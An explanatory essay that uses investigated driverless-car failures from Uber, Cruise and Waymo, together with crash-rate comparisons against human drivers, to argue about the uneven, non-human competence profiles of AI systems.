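# What driverless-car failures show about the uneven competence of AI systems

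## What does it mean to call a machine's competence uneven or alien?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car, within set limits, without a human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, uses one to run robotaxis, driverless passenger cars for hire, in 15 American cities. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes, by Waymo's count, than human drivers would have had over that distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also favoured the cars.

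On 18 May 2026, seven cars from Waymo's fleet drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, so its good record doesn't cover the kind of road where this happened. Still, the failure seems odd alongside that record, because people expect someone who drives very well to notice a row of cones.

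The closed-lane failures may show only that a good driver sometimes errs. Or these machines may be good and bad at different things than people are, so that a good average record would be little help in predicting where they will fail next. In that case, the same might be true of AI systems that have nothing to do with driving.

### How a driverless car works

Waymo (2020) describes three main kinds of sensor on its cars. Cameras detect colour, which matters for traffic lights and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Radar tracks the presence and speed of other road users and keeps working in rain and fog. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The car also carries a detailed map that the company made beforehand, showing kerbs, lane markings and stop signs. The car works out its position by matching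 the sensor readings to this map.

The software then has three jobs. Perception finds and labels what is around the car. Prediction forecasts what other road users will do. Planning chooses the car's route, speed, lane and steering.

An error in perception, prediction or planning can look the same from the roadside. When cones close a freeway lane, perception has to label the objects as cones and also register that together they close the lane. Prediction has to allow for drivers ahead merging out of it. Planning has to give the closure more weight than other events, such as a fast car coming up behind. According to Waymo, in the May incidents the system failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, so the fault could have been in perception, planning or both.

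Test data suggest that failures can start at any stage of this chain. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted the reasons companies gave California when their test cars dropped out of automated mode in 2022 and 2023. Prediction accounted for about 24% of the cases with a known cause, planning for 21% and perception for 17%. I would not rely heavily on these shares.

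Human test drivers initiated 86% of these disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution, and just 4% of the reports included a distinct description of what happened.

Engineers write some of a driverless car's software by hand and produce the rest by machine learning. For the learned parts, a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit examples, such as images with the cones marked, without anyone writing a definition of a cone. By 2020 Waymo had more than 20 million miles of public driving and 15 billion simulated miles to train on. The learned parts are not guaranteed to work where the road differs from the training examples, a difference that researchers call distribution shift.

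Companies deal with this partly by restricting where the cars go. Every robotaxi has an operational design domain, the places and conditions its makers designed it for, and regulators can narrow it further. NHTSA recorded that, after trouble with flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps by 20 April 2026 while still working on a full remedy. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

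A software fix goes to the whole fleet, and no population of human drivers learns that way. Waymo began sending out its fix for the closed-lane problem on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. But flaws spread the same way, so cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, which is called a correlated failure. Closed-lane incidents also continued after the June update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more between 1 October and 9 November, none of them with a collision.

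### Profiles and averages

A competence profile is how well a system does on each kind of task or situation, as opposed to its average over all of them. An invented example shows how much the average can leave out. It compares two drivers by their errors per 1,000 encounters with each of four situations.

| Situation | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Junctions | 2 | 1 |
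| Rain at night | 4 | 0 |
| Road works | 3 | 9 |
| Average, if all four are equally common | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The four situations are never equally common in practice. A driver's overall error rate is the sum of the error rates in each situation, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose road works make up 1% of encounters and the other three situations 33% each. Driver A's overall rate is then 2.34 per 1,000 and Driver B's is 0.42. B looks more than five times as good, but still errs three times as often at road works. If road works grew to 40% of encounters, with 20% for each of the others, B would have the higher overall rate, at 3.8 against 2.6, even though neither driver's ability had changed.

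Some variation between situations is normal. Most people drive worse in rain at night than in ordinary traffic, and an instructor could have guessed Driver A's figures. A profile is uneven, or jagged, when its highs and lows are not what we would expect from human ability, like Driver B's perfect record in the dark and wet next to nine errors at road works. Calling a profile alien means that its strengths and weaknesses do not match a human's, and implies nothing about consciousness or motives.

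How uneven a profile looks also depends on how finely one divides the situations. All nine of Driver B's errors might come from freeway closures and none from road works on city streets, but a table with four rows would not show this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI as having pockets of high competence and holes of high error, where a small change in wording or format can determine whether the model succeeds. A model with a very good average can then be hard to use, because the user cannot tell which requests it is likely to get wrong. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a much coarser division, into ten broad cognitive domains, and also finds current AI highly uneven across them.

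Uneven competence is hard to predict. A driving examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and infers how the learner will cope with roads that weren't on the test. This works fairly well because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions go badly wrong for AI systems, and that the type of failure therefore matters as well as the number.

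### Performance and competence

A table of errors records what a system did. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) explains why it is risky to infer from such a record what the system can do. Competence here means the underlying knowledge or capacity, while performance is behaviour when the occasion calls for that knowledge. For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

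Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate what a creature knows from what it can do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet when researchers showed infants objects that floated without support, the infants stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They knew something about gravity but lacked the motor control to act on it. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky was the opposite case. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so the vocal tract could not fully explain the failure.

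Firestone recommends the same care with machines and gives three ways to take it. One is to impose human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to an image, usually invisible to people, can make software mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers required the changes to fool software that processed images through a simulated retina, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly. Another way is to impose the machine's limits on people. Image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. The third way is to fit the task to each party. Human accuracy drops sharply when a cropped patch of an image gets too small. The networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but only because the experimenters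 had picked the patches to suit people. On patches chosen for the networks, their accuracy dropped sharply too.

Some differences remain after this kind of analysis. Image networks of that period could barely learn to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found nothing in the labels, the images or the task that unfairly disadvantaged the networks, and considered the difference deep.

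People also tend to apply the distinction in only one direction. As *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out, researchers readily suspect that a language model's success doesn't reflect a real ability, but much less often ask whether its failure hides one. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) describes a related bias, anthropofabulation, which means scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what humans do. People are only sometimes the alert, sober drivers who would never miss a row of cones. Khan and colleagues list inattention, drowsiness and driving under the influence among the causes of human crashes.

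Calling the test unfair is a weak defence for a product on a public road, since coping with the road is the job and Waymo had chosen to offer freeway rides. Cones and signs do suit human eyes, and a car might do better with closures entered directly in its map. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones. Whether the car lacked a capacity or failed to use one makes no difference to a construction worker in the closed lane, but it matters a good deal for predicting the next failure. A system that cannot recognise a closure is at risk wherever cones close a lane, while one that recognises closures but ranks another hazard above them is at risk only when such a hazard turns up.

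### The argument from cars to other AI systems

The case for treating driverless-car failures as evidence about AI in general runs through four premises to a conclusion:

1. The failures are real, in that they reveal gaps in what the systems can do and not merely unusual or unfair tests.
2. They differ in kind from the failures of human drivers.
3. Their cause lies in how the driving systems learn.
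4. Other AI systems learn in the same way.
5. So other AI systems will have hidden gaps too.

Each premise can be false on its own. Nobody disputes that the cars entered the closed lanes, but as the question of priorities shows, they could have done so without lacking a capacity.

Determining whether these failures differ in kind from human ones requires comparing them with those of actual drivers over many cases, because a single strange video is not enough evidence. Khan and colleagues expect automated systems to make some of the same types of error as people, in recognition, decision and control, as well as new types. A car that enters a closed lane while avoiding another vehicle may be making an error more like a flustered human driver's than it appears.

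Learning may not be the cause of these failures. A wrong priority could come from a rule that an engineer wrote, and a missed closure from an out-of-date map. Either would be a fact about one company's engineering. But learning could plausibly produce such gaps too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets. Sensible taxi routes cover only a small part of what a city allows, so the models could fit the training data without getting the rest right. A related possibility is shortcut learning, in which a system learns a cue that works on the training data but is not the feature that matters.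 *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes one such cue, the ruler in photographs of skin cancers.

The fourth premise depends heavily on the phrase "in the same way". A driving system and a chatbot both learn from examples, but the examples are very different, and the driving system operates within limits that its makers can change. There is some evidence that AI systems resemble one another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several systems on eight dimensions and found profiles of broadly similar shape at different overall levels. Language was among the strengths, while the weaknesses included object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. This makes it more plausible that general-purpose models share gaps with one another, but it doesn't show that they have the same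 gaps as a driving system.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the gaps are hidden, and that depends on who has looked for them. Driver B makes nine errors per 1,000 encounters with road works. If the errors are independent, about 330 such encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester targeting road works could arrange that many. In ordinary driving, where road works make up 1% of encounters, reaching the same chance would take about 33,000 encounters of all kinds.

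## What went wrong in the driverless-car failures that have been explained?

Seven driverless-car failures, or groups of similar failures, have public explanations detailed enough to show roughly where the software went wrong. They range from a fatal crash in 2018 to failures involving closed freeway lanes in 2026. This section divides perception into sensing, when a camera, radar or lidar picks something up, and labelling, when the software gives it a type, such as pedestrian or vehicle. The software then makes predictions and, as part of planning, chooses an action. It also has to track objects by linking detections from one moment to the next, so that they count as one object with a speed and a history. Tracking problems contributed to both cases in which a car badly hurt someone.

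### Pedestrians the sensors had picked up

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber was developing the car's driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the system recorded, to a tenth of a second.

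The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The system tracked her from then on but kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
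| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted each object's path from a typical goal for that type of object and the places where it had already detected the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along it. But whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier locations. Without them it had no record of movement, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction accounted for the woman's movement across the road, though she was walking the whole time.

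The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and doing so would have helped only if the label had lasted. The system gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed speed and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

For much of this time the car had room to stop. It was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, which it took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, the car could have stopped from its speed in about 140 feet, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

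The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and another design decision then delayed and limited its braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they had the system hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, if the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the system would only slow gradually and sound an alert, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

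The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. This is a reasonable verdict on a test of unfinished software, but it only explains why nobody caught the error, which began with the labels. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when it could not avoid an impact.

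The second pedestrian survived with severe injuries. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars set off towards a crosswalk that a woman had entered against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then pulled away, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

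Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and released a redacted version of its analysis (Cruise, 2024). Koopman's more critical *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines Exponent's timeline with one from a law firm's report. According to both accounts, the robotaxi detected, labelled and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her.

About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, so the likely collision in the next lane did not affect its plans. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software's tracking of her became intermittent. When the robotaxi eventually braked, it was responding to an unidentified obstruction in front of it.

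Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented any contact if it had started 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. The system sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman thinks the warning signs came much earlier, when she was stranded in a traffic lane and then a collision happened a few feet away. He notes that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions. He also criticises the robotaxi's acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the robotaxi arrived, but California law still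 requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

There is less disagreement about the dragging. After an impact, the collision software inferred which side of the car was involved from the object's last tracked position. The car's own body hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software didn't register this and the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

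The car reached 7.7 mph before its final stop. It stopped because the woman's body resisted the movement, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

The robotaxi drove on after hitting a pedestrian because its collision software had the wrong location for her, and its rule for a person hit from the side still allowed the car to move. Exponent ruled out the loss of her pedestrian label as the cause, because the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*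 (2024) suggests that, as a simple precaution, the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again.

### A towed truck and stopped school buses

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low speed, and nobody was hurt.

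Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to the system's ability to predict where a towed vehicle would go, which could fail when the vehicle stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the one towing it. Waymo did not explain why, but the software may have relied on the direction a vehicle faces, which is normally a good guide to where it is heading. A human driver who saw the tow truck would understand that the pickup had to go wherever the truck pulled it.

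The second collision adds little evidence about how common the flaw was, because the second car met the same pickup and presumably had the same software, so it was likely to behave the same way. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare and updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. The regulator, NHTSA, was still interested in the general problem that June. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it asked how the system handled objects that are normally stationary but appear to be moving, such as something on a trailer.

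In the school-bus failures, the cars often stopped correctly at first but then drove on. An American school bus shows flashing red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car coming out of a side street in Atlanta stopped for such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

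Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this kind of behaviour to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid "impeding" priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then move out of the way.

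The rule about not blocking buses had been in the software before without causing this problem. It became dangerous when the predictions feeding into it changed, so testing either part alone could have missed the fault. The fix changed how the car chose its actions, so that it would no longer put getting out of a vehicle's way above staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, it considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

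That explanation began to look incomplete in November 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately, including two from January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause. One Austin case also involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

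Waymo's school-bus incidents may have become less frequent after the software fix, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and the rest fell within those two months, the monthly rate would have dropped by about three-quarters, even without allowing for any growth in the fleet. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total count is not public and that the query is not a finding. Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citations since March. Still, incidents continued after the fix, so either the update did not fully correct the fault Waymo described, or the cars have at least one other fault around school buses that nobody has publicly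 explained.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026) came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. The road had a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed."

So the sensors had detected the water and the software had recognised that it might be too deep. According to Waymo, the fault was in how its cars responded, because on faster roads they could slow down for such water instead of stopping.

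The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about how much the system had determined. Most water on a road is harmless, and stopping for every puddle in fast traffic would be dangerous. Waymo has not published the system's estimate of the depth or explained why the car slowed down instead of stopping. If the software badly underestimated the depth, perception was partly at fault after all. If it had good evidence that the road was impassable, the choice to continue is much harder to defend.

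The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system. The tighter weather limits and revised maps made the same situation less likely to recur but did not fix the system's failure to stop.

### Barriers and closed lanes

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, injuring nobody. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions when it questioned the company, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. The investigation also covered collisions with parked vehicles and cases of cars driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

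Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to how the system detected the barrier "or" how it responded, wording that covers almost every stage from sensing to action. A thin chain across a driveway may be hard for a sensor to detect, and a person could miss it at night too. A gate is much larger, so a car that hits one may have detected it and responded wrongly. The report does not separate the two kinds of collision.

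Waymo changed only the software in the 1,212 vehicles it recalled, and expected the change to make collisions with barriers much less likely. This suggests that the existing sensors could probably detect many of the barriers. The software may still have discarded weak signals from a chain, mislabelled a gate, or failed to treat a correctly labelled gate as a reason to stop.

Waymo was more specific about some of the freeway failures. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the cars had not recognised the signs. The fault was therefore in perception, but Waymo did not say whether the sensors missed the signs or the software misread them.

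Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, its cars drove between the cones seven times in the Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, who gave one of the few descriptions that did not come from the company. He said that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes were coming together.

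Slade's description fits a car that was dealing with other traffic as it reached the cones. That would suggest wrong priorities, one of the two causes Waymo linked with "and/or", but one passenger's impression isn't enough to confirm it. Waymo addressed both causes by improving its cars' recognition of construction zones and giving a higher priority to staying out of them. It also made the cars slow down when they detected they might already be in one.

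More entries followed in the autumn, and in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the company had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. Rivers describes a second recall on the same day, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. The cars had also failed to stay stopped for school buses, though the cause may well be different.

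### Who wrote the explanations

Companies wrote or paid for most of these accounts. Only the Tempe crash has a finished report from an independent investigator, and Uber supplied the data for it. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on information from Cruise and stated that it could not guarantee that the information was complete. The public version of its analysis has long passages blacked out. Koopman, an outsider, read the same evidence differently, but he had no separate source of data that could reveal anything Cruise left out.

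NHTSA requires companies to report such a crash after one day, ten days and thirty days. Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the robotaxi had moved off again and dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a paralegal had been mainly responsible for preparing the reports, with little oversight from the company's lawyers. The firm blamed poor leadership and did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive.

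Waymo itself wrote the five Waymo recall reports discussed here, and in none of them did it state a cause in the field that the federal form provides for the cause of the defect. Some of the reports explain a good deal elsewhere, and the account of the school-bus fault is detailed enough to be useful. But a company that may face lawsuits has reasons to word such reports cautiously, and outsiders don't have the sensor logs they would need to check them.

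The seven cases are also not a fair sample of everything that goes wrong, because they were serious, repeated or embarrassing enough to produce a public record. They can show that a certain kind of fault occurs, but not how common it is.

### Where the faults lay

| Case | Had the system detected the hazard? | Stage at fault | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | Labelling, then prediction and choice of action | Independent investigation |
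| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes, but it lost track of her | Tracking and choice of action, with a map error | Company's consultants, partly redacted |
| Waymo, towed truck, 2023 | Apparently | Prediction | Company names the stage but gives no reason |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Unclear | Detection or response | Left open |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Yes | Prediction, then choice of action | Company's account, with later incidents unexplained |
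| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Yes | Choice of action | Company's account, with no depth estimate |
| Waymo, freeway closures, 2026 | Unclear | Perception in Phoenix; perception, choice of action or both in the Bay Area | Partly open |

In five of the seven cases the system had apparently detected the hazard, though to a bystander most of the seven would look like failures of perception. Perception did fail in some ways: Uber's labels were wrong, Cruise's software lost the woman's position and the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. But the larger failure was often in working out what a detected hazard meant for the car, or which goal came first. An object that has been moving across the road will probably keep doing so whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. A collision in the next lane can throw someone into the car's own lane. Waiting for children to get off a bus matters more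 than keeping out of the bus's way. Better sensors might have helped Cruise's robotaxi locate the woman at its bumper, but they would have been little help to a car that had stopped for a school bus and then drove off.

Some of these gaps came from engineers' decisions. Uber's engineers designed its system to discard an object's history and delay emergency braking, and Cruise's robotaxi pulled over under a set procedure for side impacts. These cases weaken the premise that such failures come from how driving systems learn, but they do not rule out learning as a cause. Cruise's predictions came from a learned model, and Waymo has not explained how its cars came to misjudge the towed pickup.

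## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers, on average and in the kinds of mistakes they make?

The investigated failures show what can go wrong in a driverless car, but not how often. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires crash counts, mileage and a human crash rate, and most of the usable data come from Waymo. Its cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026 and had been in about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, so it reports 82% fewer. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, or 95% fewer. These totals include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

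Waymo compares its crash rate with a human benchmark calculated from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The benchmark excludes freeways. Because crashes are more common on dense city streets, Waymo gives more weight to the human rate in the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off, which Waymo does not adjust for underreporting, were 82% less common.

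Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, which could account for some of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021, using claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even a scratch, while human drivers often report nothing. They started with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then read the descriptions and discarded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with a person driving,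 or could not be called crashes.

For the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of them. Sixty-four of those crashes involved a Waymo car without a human driver, over about 50 million miles of driving.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers included every "maybe" in Waymo's count.

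The two comparisons differ most for San Francisco, mainly because they use different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix the figures are 1.33 and 1.95. The adjustment for unreported crashes would explain the Phoenix gap almost exactly, but only a small part of the San Francisco gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive.

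Waymo's weighting probably gives a fairer comparison for cars that drive in the city, but it makes the size of the improvement depend a good deal on a statistical model. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes in San Francisco on both benchmarks, with 76% fewer on one and 90% fewer on the other.

### What the crash types can show

Teoh and colleagues also compared crash rates by type. A ratio of 1 means that Waymo's cars had that type of crash as often per mile as human drivers did. The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true ratios that are plausible given the data.

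| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.09 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
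| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Driverless cars rear-end other vehicles much less often than human drivers do, but it is unclear whether they are worse around cyclists. They had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. The interval for this comparison runs from well under half the human rate to nearly four times it, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers around cyclists or much more dangerous.

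If Waymo's cars had crashes with cyclists at 0.32 of the human rate, the same as their overall figure, 0.8 such crashes would be expected, and three or more would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The study covered about ten types of crash, so one result like that is not surprising. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and include nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected for human drivers, so the apparent weakness was probably noise. The fixed-object figure is based on a single crash, so it cannot establish that the cars are better than people at avoiding posts and walls.

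Waymo's advantage over human drivers does differ between some types of crash. In its figures to June 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than the human benchmark (15, against 404 expected), while crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were only 48% less common (88, against 169 expected). In the earlier study, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. A car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it, although a car that brakes unexpectedly may contribute to some of these crashes. The difference therefore probably has more to do with other people's driving than with gaps in the cars' abilities.

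Crash data are a poor guide to the cars' own mistakes for the same reason. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Ten crashes are far too few to show what the cars do well and badly.

Many of the odd failures barely appear in these data. Waymo's 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers fell within the study period, yet the 736 incidents include only nine collisions with fixed objects across all companies. At least seven of the 16 must have been left out or put in another category. Some may have been left out because they happened in car parks or private driveways. Crash rates also don't count cases where a car enters a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

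The study's results also apply to only one company, on surface streets in four cities, up to the end of 2024, before Waymo's freeway service began and before the closed-lane failures. Neither comparison covers enough miles to settle much about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the study were in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles, so they would have been in about one over the same distance. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo considers even that distance too short for a statistically significant result.

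### Dawn, dusk and turns

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) reported a more striking unevenness in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 California crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at or near the same place, on the same type of road and at a similar time. They then estimated which circumstances distinguished the two groups.

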